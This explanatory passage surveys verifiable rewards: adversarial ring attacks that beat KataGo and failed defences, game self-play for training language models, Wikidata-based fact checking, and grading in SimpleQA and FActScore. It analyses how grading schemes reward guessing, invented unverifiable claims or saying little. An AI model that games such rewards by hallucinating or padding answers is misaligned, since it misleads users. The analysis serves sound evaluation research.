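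The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, but its wins against KataGo are real and didn't come from fooling the checker. A win shows only that these moves beat this opponent. People treat results as a measure of skill because, among ordinary players, someone who beats a champion can usually beat a beginner, but this isn't true of the attacker. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start.

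### Three attempts to fix it

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written ring positions. The original attack soon stopped working. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two of its own by training new attackers against each.

For one of their own defences, they trained KataGo in nine rounds. In each round, an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then learned to resist it. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might judge a group's safety by a local method that fails on large rings.

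| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | "gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | new ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
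| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained attack nearly always failed against the version with nine rounds of training when that version searched more deeply. But every defence lost to some new attack, and most of the attacks were variations on the ring. A human who knows how to handle one of these variations can easily handle the others.

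The transformer also failed, so the convolutional design is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only itself rarely builds these rings and never faces an opponent that knows how to exploit them. Applying the rules would have scored such games correctly, but the training data didn't include them.

Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, though. In the nine-round experiment, each defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, so it saw a great many rings, with a correct result for every game. It learned to beat the attackers it had met but still lost to the next one, because it hadn't learned a general rule that covered other positions. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

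### Games as training for language models

Several teams now use games to teach language models to reason, because games need no answer key and keep providing harder problems as the opponent improves. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a betting game with a three-card deck) and a simple trading negotiation. One model plays both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move, and a program applies the rules and awards +1, 0 or −1 at the end.

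There is no tree search here. Every move a player makes in a winning game gets the same credit, as does every word of reasoning behind it. Some roles are also easier to win from, so the method keeps a running average $b_{G,p}$ of the results for each game $G$ and role $p$, and subtracts it from the result $R_p$:

$$A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}.$$

If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.3, a win in that role counts as +0.7 and a loss as −1.3. For the second player, who averages −0.3, a win counts as +1.3. When each role's average was not subtracted in this way, the models gradually stopped reasoning and wrote only their moves.

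The researchers then gave the models eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, none of which involved the games.

| Model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 |

Training against random opponents didn't help, and training against a fixed model helped less than self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that an opponent that keeps improving forces the model to develop general habits such as working through cases.

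Only base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions, made large gains. The last two models in the table had already received instruction or reasoning training and gained two points or less. Base models may therefore be learning from the games to write out careful reasoning, which they could also learn in other ways.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *GameSmith*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing the three *SPIRAL* games, and its average on 13 tests rose from 45.5 to 60.6. Training it instead on the same amount of text from the larger model's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems raised the average to 60.8. Self-play on the three games after the imitation stage added only 1.9 points, and between 0.2 and 1.1 points for three other models. For one of those, Mistral-Nemo, imitating game play lowered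 the average from 43.1 to 42.7, while imitating solutions to the ordinary problems raised it to 53.7.

Self-play may still be useful despite this comparison. In *SPIRAL*, base models improved without a larger model to imitate, while the ordinary problems in *GameSmith* needed stored answers to filter out wrong solutions. New games also helped more than the original three. With 26 more games written by a language model, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 62.5 through imitation and 64.9 through self-play with an improved baseline.

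When a language model writes the games, however, the rules can be wrong. The code can run without errors and still give the wrong winner. Li and colleagues had a second model, from a different family, program each game independently from the same description, and they rejected the game if the two versions ever gave different results. This catches most mistakes made by only one model, but not cases where both misread the description in the same way.

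A win can also reward a model for learning things that are useless outside the game. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stratagem* that a model can win at poker by calculating expected values, which is useful elsewhere, or by remembering that a king beats a queen, which isn't, and that both earn the same reward. When they reran *SPIRAL* with its official code, Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the AMC 2023 mathematics competition fell from 50% before training to 45% after, whereas the original paper reported a rise from 42% to 62%. The test has only 40 questions, so the drop is just two questions, and the rerun found a gain of 18 points on another mathematics test.

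Their remedy is to have GPT-4 rate how general the reasoning in each game is, from 0 to 1, and multiply the game's advantage by the rating. They report better scores than *SPIRAL* on eight of nine tests, but the reward now depends on GPT-4's ratings as well as on the rules. The advantage is also usually negative in a lost game, so a loser who reasoned in general terms gets the full penalty, while one who relied on card-game tricks gets almost none. A separate bonus for reasoning that develops over the game can offset only a small part of this.

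## Wikidata: facts stored in a knowledge base

Developers can automatically check facts such as a scientist's birthplace or a country's capital against a knowledge base, a database that stores facts in a form that programs can look up. The best-known open one is Wikidata, which the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, launched in 2012. Anyone can edit it, and bots have copied much of its content from other databases. An earlier knowledge base, Freebase, opened in 2007. Google bought the company that ran it and closed it in 2016 in favour of Wikidata, but researchers still use old copies.

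### What an entry records

The basic unit is the triple, which consists of a subject, a property and a value, such as (Kazakhstan, capital, Astana). Each subject has its own identifier, so Elvis Presley the singer (Q303) and the album *Elvis Presley* (Q610926) stay separate. But a bare triple doesn't show when the fact was true, and Kazakhstan moved its capital from Almaty to Astana in 1997. Wikidata therefore lets editors attach more information to a triple, and the result is called a statement. The two capitals could be stored like this:

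| Part of the statement | Former capital | Present capital |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and property | Kazakhstan, capital | Kazakhstan, capital |
| Value | Almaty | Astana |
| Qualifier | end time: 1997 | start time: 1997 |
| Rank | normal | preferred |
| Reference | a source for the claim | a source for the claim |

Qualifiers narrow the claim, often with a date. The rank indicates which value programs should use. "Preferred" marks the current or best-supported value, and "deprecated" marks a known error. Properties can also have constraints, such as a rule that a territory normally has one capital, but a violation produces a warning and doesn't block the edit.

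Library Carpentry's *Reference*, a glossary for people learning to use Wikidata, defines a statement as a claim about an item, optionally with references and qualifiers. An entry is therefore evidence that someone recorded a claim, often with a source. The source may itself be wrong, and some references show only that a bot imported the value from Wikipedia.

In October 2026, Wikidata had more than 123 million entries for things, properties and words. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.70 billion statements in a copy of Wikidata dated 1 November 2025. About 72% of them had at least one reference, and 36% had at least one qualifier.

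The share of true statements is harder to measure. Shen and colleagues' software flagged 2.7% of facts as possibly conflicting with another, for example because a property that should have one value had two. Human checks suggested that 74% of the flags were right, so roughly 2% of facts conflict with another entry. The share of false statements could be much higher, since most errors have no competing entry to conflict with. The builders of YAGO, a related knowledge base originally extracted from Wikipedia and WordNet, checked a sample by hand and estimated that about 95% of its facts were correct. *FactNet* reports a precision of 92.1%, which is the share of matched Wikipedia passages that express the statement they were matched to. A match counts as correct even if Wikipedia and Wikidata contain the same mistake, so this figure doesn't measure how many statements are true.

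### From a triple to a reward

To turn triples into a training signal, a developer chooses triples and writes a question for each, usually from a template such as "What is the capital of {s}?". A program then links the name in the model's answer to an identifier and compares it with the stored value. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, though errors can occur at each of these steps.

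The choice of triples limits what the model is tested on. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions made from Wikidata and kept only subjects with a single stored value. This cut PopQA, one of their question sets, from about 14,000 questions to 13,000. The filter makes grading easier but excludes people like Marie Curie, who was both a physicist and a chemist. It also doesn't guarantee a single right answer, because editors may have recorded only one of several true values.

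Writing a fact as a question can lose information that the identifier contained. One of the paper's examples is "What is the capital of Arno?", with "Florence" as the right answer and "Rome" as a wrong one. The question only makes sense for Arno, a short-lived department of Napoleon's empire, but most people know the Arno as a river. Templates can also be ambiguous. The paper lists "Where is {s} located?" as the template for two different properties in EntityQuestions, another question set, so the same question about a building could have a campus as its stored answer for one property and a city for the other.

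The same list pairs the property for a player's position with "What is {s} famous for?" and the property for notable works with "What position does {s} play?". This swap may be only an error in the paper's table, but if the training questions had it too, about 9,700 of the 175,000 listed questions would have answers that don't fit.

Linking names to items is difficult because one thing can have several names and one name can refer to several things. Astana was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022, so a program that compares spellings would reject "Nur-Sultan" as a match for "Astana". Looking up stored aliases fixes this if someone has entered them. But a program that accepts any item with a matching name could confuse the country of Georgia with the American state.

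Values can also differ in precision. If Wikidata gives Curie's birthplace as Warsaw and her birth date as 7 November 1867, "Poland" and "1867" don't match. Shen and colleagues wrote rules that treat some such statements as equivalent, for example by shortening dates or converting units. Looser rules reject fewer correct answers but accept more wrong ones. When Shen and colleagues checked groups of statements that their software had merged, 0.5% of the groups merged under strict rules were wrong, compared with 1.7% under looser rules.

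### Facts that change

Wikidata changes constantly, and Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikidata API endpoints* describes a live stream of every update and deletion. Training runs generally use a frozen copy so that the same answer is graded the same way throughout. If a country elects a new prime minister after the copy was made, the checker rejects the new name and accepts the old one, so training rewards an outdated answer.

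Some benchmarks rely on very old copies of knowledge bases. In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) used three question sets to test a system for detecting wrong answers. Two of the sets rely on Freebase, so their stored answers can't reflect anything that changed after Freebase closed in 2016.

A question that includes a date avoids this problem. The answer to "What was the capital of Kazakhstan in 1995?" will always be Almaty, and a program can find it by comparing 1995 with the dates in the qualifiers, if editors have entered them. Another option is to leave out changing facts. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) told the language model that filtered their training questions to reject time-sensitive ones with words such as "now", "current" or "latest", along with questions that might have several correct answers. This removes many unfair verdicts, but the model gets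 no practice on the facts most likely to have changed since it was trained.

### When there is no entry

Suppose a model outputs the claim that a chemist was born in Lyon, and the knowledge base has no birthplace for her. Under a closed-world reading, anything missing from the base is false, so the claim counts as wrong. An open-world reading treats the missing entry as unknown, so the claim can't be marked right or wrong.

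Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014) used a compromise in *Knowledge Vault*, a Google project that extracted 1.6 billion candidate facts from the web and estimated how likely each was to be true. They needed examples of true and false facts to train the system, and took them from Freebase. A closed-world reading would have been hopeless, since Freebase had no birthplace for 71% of the people in it and no nationality for 75%. Let $O(s,p)$ be the set of values stored for subject $s$ and property $p$. Their rule, the local closed-world assumption, labels a candidate value $o$ as follows:

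$$\text{label}(s,p,o) = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } o \in O(s,p), \\ \text{false} & \text{if } o \notin O(s,p) \text{ and } O(s,p) \neq \varnothing, \\ \text{none} & \text{if } O(s,p) = \varnothing. \end{cases}$$

If the knowledge base has any value for a subject's property, the rule treats its list of values as complete. This is sensible for birthplaces but not for occupations or children, because editors often record only some of them.

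Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. The knowledge base confirms 40 true claims and contradicts 10 false ones. It neither confirms nor contradicts the other 50, of which 40 are true and 10 are false. For 15 of those 50, the knowledge base has a different value for a property that can have several values, and 12 of those 15 claims are true.

| Reading | Accepted | Rejected | True claims rejected | No verdict |
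|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed world | 40 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Open world | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Local closed world | 40 | 25 | 12 | 35 |

The closed-world reading scores every claim, but two-thirds of its rejections are wrong. The open-world reading makes no mistakes in this example but leaves half the claims unscored. Its estimate of the model's accuracy, 40 out of 50 or 80%, is correct only because the unscored claims are also 80% true. In practice, facts missing from the base tend to be obscure, and models tend to be less accurate on them. If only 25 of the 50 unscored claims were true, the model's real accuracy would be 65%, but the measured figure would still be 80%.

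Each reading also encourages different behaviour in training. Under a closed-world reward, a model learns to make only claims that are already in the base. Suppose instead that confirmed claims score +1, contradicted claims score −1 and claims the base can't check score 0. A checkable claim with probability $p$ of being right then scores $2p - 1$ on average. That is negative when $p$ is below one half, so the model would score higher by making claims that the base doesn't cover, even invented ones.

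Sawczyn and colleagues label an answer a hallucination if it isn't among the question's stored answers, which is in effect a local closed-world reading. In the test set for PUGG, a Polish set of questions based on Wikidata, they labelled 63% of the outputs as hallucinations and 25% as correct. The rest were refusals to answer. Some of the 63% may be true answers that nobody had recorded. The detector learns from these labels, so it would learn to flag such answers too.

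A Wikidata search can return nothing even when the fact is there. Wikidata's query service outgrew its software, and the Wikimedia Foundation moved entries for academic journal articles to a separate query service. The split became final in January 2026, according to *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* (Bluerasberry, 2026). A checker that still queries only the main service for a journal article's author may find nothing, even though the entry is still in Wikidata.

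### Training on triples, and training on text

*PretrainRL* uses triples directly, but no program checks the model's answers during training. Liu and colleagues first asked each model many questions of the same type, such as "Who was the composer of {s}?", and recorded the 20 answers that it gave most often. They then paired the stored answer to each question with five of those common answers as wrong alternatives. The models learned from these pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. With $o_w$ for the stored answer, $o_l$ for the wrong one and $x$ for the question, the loss is

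$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_l \mid x)}\right) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CT}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The last term is ordinary training on the question with its stored answer, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

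That last term is necessary because the first depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If the right answer falls from 1% to 0.5% and the wrong one falls from 40% to 4%, the first term improves even though the model is now less likely to be right. DPO alone did in fact lower accuracy on PopQA for all three models in the main comparison:

| Accuracy on PopQA | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-8B |
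|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.1% | 16.3% | 23.7% |
| DPO alone | 9.7% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Ordinary training on the stored answers | 30.0% | 38.5% | 13.4% |
| Iterative RPO, an earlier preference method | 32.5% | 41.2% | 33.8% |
| PretrainRL | 37.7% | 48.6% | 50.2% |

PretrainRL also did best on a second set of Wikidata questions, where Qwen3-4B rose from 20.7% to 46.2%. But the paper describes no held-out questions, and the training data repeated PopQA three times, so the scores probably measure how well the models memorised those answers. Memorising is a reasonable goal for isolated facts such as birthplaces, which can't be worked out from one another. The scores aren't evidence that the models became more accurate about anything else, and Qwen3-4B fell from 71.8% to 66.1% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

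The method excludes the stored answer from the wrong alternatives but doesn't check whether any of those alternatives are also true. About an eighth of the PopQA questions ask for the genre of a work or artist. If Wikidata lists a band only as "blues rock" and the model often answers "rock", training can teach it that "rock" is wrong.

*KnowRL*, despite its name and its references to a "knowledge base", checks claims against text and not triples. Ren and colleagues matched each training question to passages from a November 2023 copy of the English Wikipedia. The model makes several attempts at the question, and GPT-4o-mini, another language model, splits the reasoning in each attempt into atomic claims and judges whether the passages support them. (FActScore, in the next section, checks long texts in a similar way.) The total reward is

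$$R = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{correct}} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if the passages support claim $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $M$ is the number of claims. The format reward is +1 or −1. The correctness reward is +2 for a right answer, +1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer.

The last term is a closed-world reward. If an attempt makes ten claims, eight of them true, and the passages support only four, it earns 0.4. This term has limited influence because it can add at most 1 to the reward, while switching from a wrong answer to a refusal adds 2.

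On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, training cut DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised its refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model got about five questions right before training and about five after, so it had learned to decline more often without learning more answers. With only the format reward, 74.0% of answers were wrong. Adding the claim-checking reward raised this to 80.7%, whereas adding the correctness reward lowered it to 60.7%.

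The claim checks may still help in combination. TruthRL, a rival method that rewards only the final answer, got 61.0% of answers wrong in the same test, about three points more than KnowRL. On a second model, Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, TruthRL did better, with 56.0% wrong against KnowRL's 60.3%. But when the researchers averaged five attempts per question, KnowRL produced fewer wrong answers on both models, by 2.5 and 8.9 points.

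*FactNet* does use triples, but for a dataset and a benchmark, not as a reward for reinforcement learning. Its software links Wikidata statements to passages in 316 language editions of Wikipedia that appear to express them. In one of its tests, a system must decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. A baseline given only the claim got 38.1% right, and the version with the best search method got 70.1%. A question-answering system trained on this evidence scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, compared with 67.8% for one that used ordinary Wikipedia text.

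### Uneven coverage

Wikidata's size is a poor measure of how many questions it can answer. About a third of its items describe academic publications, according to Bluerasberry, an editor who works on tools for that material. The most common property, "cites work", appears more than 313 million times, or in about one statement in six. These entries help researchers follow citations but don't help check everyday facts, such as whether a village has a railway station. Bluerasberry also says that Wikidata has turned away large contributions since 2015 because its infrastructure couldn't handle them. The Wikimedia Foundation plans to replace the query software by mid-2027.

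The rest is uneven too. Shen and colleagues found that 77% of the people in their data are men and 22% are women. Of the subjects with map coordinates, 52% are in Europe and North America, and only 8% are in South Asia, where about a quarter of the world's population lives. Five languages supply 63% of the links between statements and Wikipedia passages, while the 200 smallest supply under 3%.

The effect of these gaps on a reward depends on how it treats missing entries. A closed-world reward would penalize true claims about a village in Bihar more often than those about a village in Burgundy. An open-world reward would leave most claims about the Bihar village unscored, so the model would get little correction on the places it probably knows least about. When Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o about 2,000 stored facts, it answered wrongly 22% of the time in English and 44% in the group of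 languages with the fewest resources. Some of this difference may come from missing aliases in smaller languages, which can make a correct answer look wrong.

### Machine-written entries

A ground-truth source has to be independent of the model it checks. Wikidata could lose some of that independence if editors or bots add statements written by language models. For example, a model might generate a false birthplace, an editor might copy it into Wikidata, and a Wikipedia infobox (the summary panel beside an article) might then display it. If a later model repeated the error, Wikidata and Wikipedia would both appear to confirm it, even though both got it from the first model. Such errors could be hard to trace because 28% of Wikidata's statements have no references.

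Triples that models write from memory are unreliable, at least on difficult subjects. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction*, had models write triples relevant to a question and then answer from them. Llama-4-Scout answered 14.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and 37.1% when it could correct and extend the triples using Wikipedia and Google Search. GPT-4o's score rose from 24.9% to 43.3% with the searches, but Gemini-2.5-flash's fell slightly. These scores measure the accuracy of the final answers rather than the triples themselves, but they suggest that a knowledge base built from such triples would be a poor checker.

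Shen and colleagues acknowledge that infoboxes can take their values from Wikidata, and they recommend using only ordinary sentences when independence matters, on the grounds that people wrote them. But some of those sentences may be machine-written, because their copy of Wikipedia dates from three years after the release of ChatGPT and their software doesn't check who wrote a sentence. A copy from before 2022 would contain far less machine-written text, but checking against it would also reject correct answers about anything that has changed since.

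## SimpleQA and FActScore: checking factual text against references

Language models usually state facts in ordinary words rather than as triples, and an answer can be a name and a date or several paragraphs. Researchers check such text in two main ways. They can ask questions that have one short answer and compare the model's response with a stored copy of that answer. They can also split a long text into atomic claims and look for support for each one in Wikipedia or search results. With both methods, another language model usually does the checking, and the reference can be wrong.

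### One stored answer per question

SimpleQA, from OpenAI, is a widely used set of 4,326 short questions. For *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to write questions with a single answer that would never change. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails this test because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. The questions also had to be hard, so annotators kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong.

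A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept the question if the two answers matched and the annotators' sources came from at least two websites. A version of ChatGPT grades a model by comparing each response with the stored answer and marking it correct, incorrect or not attempted. When the researchers read 300 graded responses, they disagreed with two of the grades.

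A third annotator answered 1,000 of SimpleQA's questions to check the stored answers. The grader marked 56 of the new answers wrong. Of these, 15 were correct answers that the grader had rejected, 13 were the third annotator's own mistakes, and 28 exposed faults in the questions or the stored answers. For example, two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. The 28 faults give an estimated error rate of about 3% for the dataset. This estimate assumes that the grader accepted no wrong answers. It also misses any mistake that all the annotators copied from the same page, and Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

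### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. The original was repetitive, with 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. The researchers, who work at Google, tracked the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at each step. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

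| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict use by AI companies | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Correct or remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
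| Accept a range around numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Most of the removals were unrelated to wrong answers. But 145 of the 1,218 questions left after balancing, or 12%, were ambiguous or had sources that disagreed. That is four times the original estimate of 3%, partly because the earlier steps favoured questions that three leading models had all got wrong. As with ImageNet-Hard, choosing harder questions also raised the share of faulty ones.

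The numerical ranges correct a different fault in the original grading instructions, which required a match down to the last significant figure. For example, the stored answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282. The old grader rejected 8,333, but the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts still need an exact match.

Wider ranges can also let errors through. The stored answer for the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour is 105 km, and the accepted range is 103 to 107 km. One model answered that the organisers shortened the race to 103 km because of extreme heat. The new grader accepts this because 103 is in range. It is instructed to ignore everything except the direct answer, so the explanation about extreme heat doesn't affect the grade, even if it is false.

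Haas and colleagues also had the original grader grade each response ten times, then read the responses whose grades varied most. Some of these listed possible answers without choosing one. The new instructions count such a list as not attempted, so a model can't gain by naming every candidate.

With search tools, models get nearly everything right, so the benchmark measures only what a model remembers. FACTS Parametric is a newer, similar test of memory. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), its questions reflect what many users ask about, and Wikipedia must support every answer, so the model probably saw the fact in training.

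### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average if it answers and 0 if it doesn't, so always answering gives it the best average score, even when $p$ is 1 in 365. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a main reason models still invent facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and in three tries it gave three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

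A model will always face some questions it can only guess at. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after initial training, even if the text contains no errors.

Reinforcement learning with the same reward strengthens the habit. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, with one lucky guess, four wrong answers and three refusals. Under GRPO, the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, so training discourages the honest refusals as much as the wrong answers.

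A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, answering beats silence only when

$$p - (1-p)k > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, set $k/(1+k) = t$, which gives

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The penalty is 1 for $t = 0.5$, 3 for $t = 0.75$ and 9 for $t = 0.9$. (The paper prints 2 for $t = 0.75$, but its formula gives 3.) At 75% confidence, the expected score is $0.75 - 0.25 \times 3 = 0$, the same as for not answering.

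Applying these penalties to the SimpleQA Verified results from September 2025 changes the ranking. All four models below have since had successors. The last two columns show points per 100 questions, calculated from the published shares.

| Model | Right | Wrong | F-score | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 55.6 | +11.7 | −75.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 52.3 | +7.2 | −80.2 |
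| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 34.9 | −28.2 | −153.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 28.3 | +2.9 | −29.7 |

Claude Opus 4 came seventh of 13 models by F-score because it left nearly two-thirds of the questions unanswered. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, it would come first, although a model that refused every question would score 0 and beat all 13. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the models' instructions didn't mention a penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question to state its confidence threshold, so that a model can decide whether to answer.

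The F-score also encourages guessing, though less strongly. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect ones and $n$ refusals, it equals $2c/(2c+2i+n)$. Replacing a refusal with an attempt adds 1 to the denominator either way, and 2 to the numerator if the answer is correct. On average, an attempt raises the F-score if its probability of being correct, $p$, is more than half the current F-score. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that threshold is about 28%.

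Any reward for refusing sets a threshold of this kind, even if its designers didn't calculate it. *KnowRL*'s correctness reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If $p$ is the probability of being correct, answering earns more on average than declining when $2p - (1-p) > 1$, so the threshold is two-thirds.

A fixed threshold suits some uses better than others, since a doctor may want more certainty than a pub quiz team. Another approach is to have the model state its confidence $s$ along with its answer, so that each user can choose a cut-off. Luo and colleagues describe an earlier reward of this kind, RLCR, which is

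$$R = r - (s - r)^2,$$

where $r$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer costs 0.81 with a stated confidence of 0.9, but only 0.01 with a stated confidence of 0.1. The average reward is highest when $s = p$, so overstating or understating confidence loses points.

Their own method, RLSR, rewards a model for being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. It pools attempts at several questions and ranks them by stated confidence. With four attempts, the weights from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. The reward for each attempt is plus its weight if the answer is right and minus its weight if it is wrong, so the most confident errors get the largest penalties. Luo and colleagues report that RLSR produces fewer errors for a given share of questions answered than RLCR or a plain right-or-wrong reward.

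### Checking a biography claim by claim

A stored answer is little help with a biography, which may contain dozens of facts in any order. In 2023, 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in such texts mixed supported and unsupported information, so grading whole sentences didn't work well either. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore scored atomic claims. If $A_y$ is the list of claims in a response $y$, and $C$ is the chosen reference, the score is

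$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[\,a \text{ is supported by } C\,].$$

FActScore tested three systems by asking each for biographies of 183 people and paying annotators to check the claims against the English Wikipedia. The share of claims that Wikipedia supported was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. Checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic way to do it.

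Later methods use the same basic pipeline. SAFE (2024) checks claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia, and VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that a search could verify. Many long-text benchmarks are now sets of prompts without reference answers, and a similar pipeline checks the responses. A July 2026 version of Meta's training study, described below, uses VeriScore on six of these benchmarks, including FActScore's biographies, LongFact and Factory, a set of especially hard, human-vetted prompts.

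Each step of the pipeline can add errors. Take the text "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won two Nobel Prizes and shared one of them with her husband."

A language model splits this text into separate claims. If it drops "one of them", the result is "She shared her Nobel Prizes with her husband", a false claim that the text never made. If it doesn't replace "She" with a name, the next step may look up the wrong woman. If it misses a claim, that claim is never checked.

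Before checking claims, the pipeline may discard opinions and claims unrelated to the prompt. Filtering too strictly hides mistakes, but if the filter is too loose, the checker has to verify opinions. When Min and colleagues looked again at 30 PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked unsupported, they found that five were subjective, such as a journalist's praise that the system had copied as fact.

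**Finding evidence.** A search may miss the relevant passage, or there may be none. Of those 30 claims, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13. Another seven failed under the closed-world reading, because Wikipedia didn't mention something that annotators expected to find there, such as an actor's gifts to charity. The choice of reference also affects the results. When *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE, the number of supported claims correlated with the original count at 0.93, but the number of unsupported claims did so at only 0.82.

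Another model reads the claim and the passages and decides whether the passages support the claim. Without the passages, ChatGPT accepted 90% of the claims in biographies it had written, although people found support for only 58%. With them, it accepted 65%, and most of its mistakes were still accepting unsupported claims.

Wikipedia can contradict itself. According to one sentence, the film *Kick* brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for debut directors, but a table correctly lists only one. PerplexityAI repeated the sentence's error, and a checker that retrieved only that sentence would accept the claim.

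FActScore reports an error rate below 2% for its automatic version, but this is the difference between the average scores from software and from people, and opposite mistakes cancel in an average. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are supported, and a checker rejects ten of the supported claims and accepts ten of the unsupported ones. It reports the correct score of 60%, although a fifth of its verdicts are wrong. The best checking method also differed between the systems being scored. One combination of models came within half a point of the human score for ChatGPT but gave PerplexityAI 61.6%, compared with a human score of 71.5%. Errors that cancel across many texts are tolerable in a benchmark, but they matter in training, because the reward for each response depends on the verdicts for its own claims.

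### How precision rewards saying little

FActScore measures precision, the share of a response's claims that are supported. A response with 17 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.85. A response with only two safe claims, both supported, scores 1.0, although it gives the reader far less information. Adding a claim raises the expected precision only if the claim's probability of being supported is higher than the current precision, so adding claims to the two-claim response cannot raise its score.

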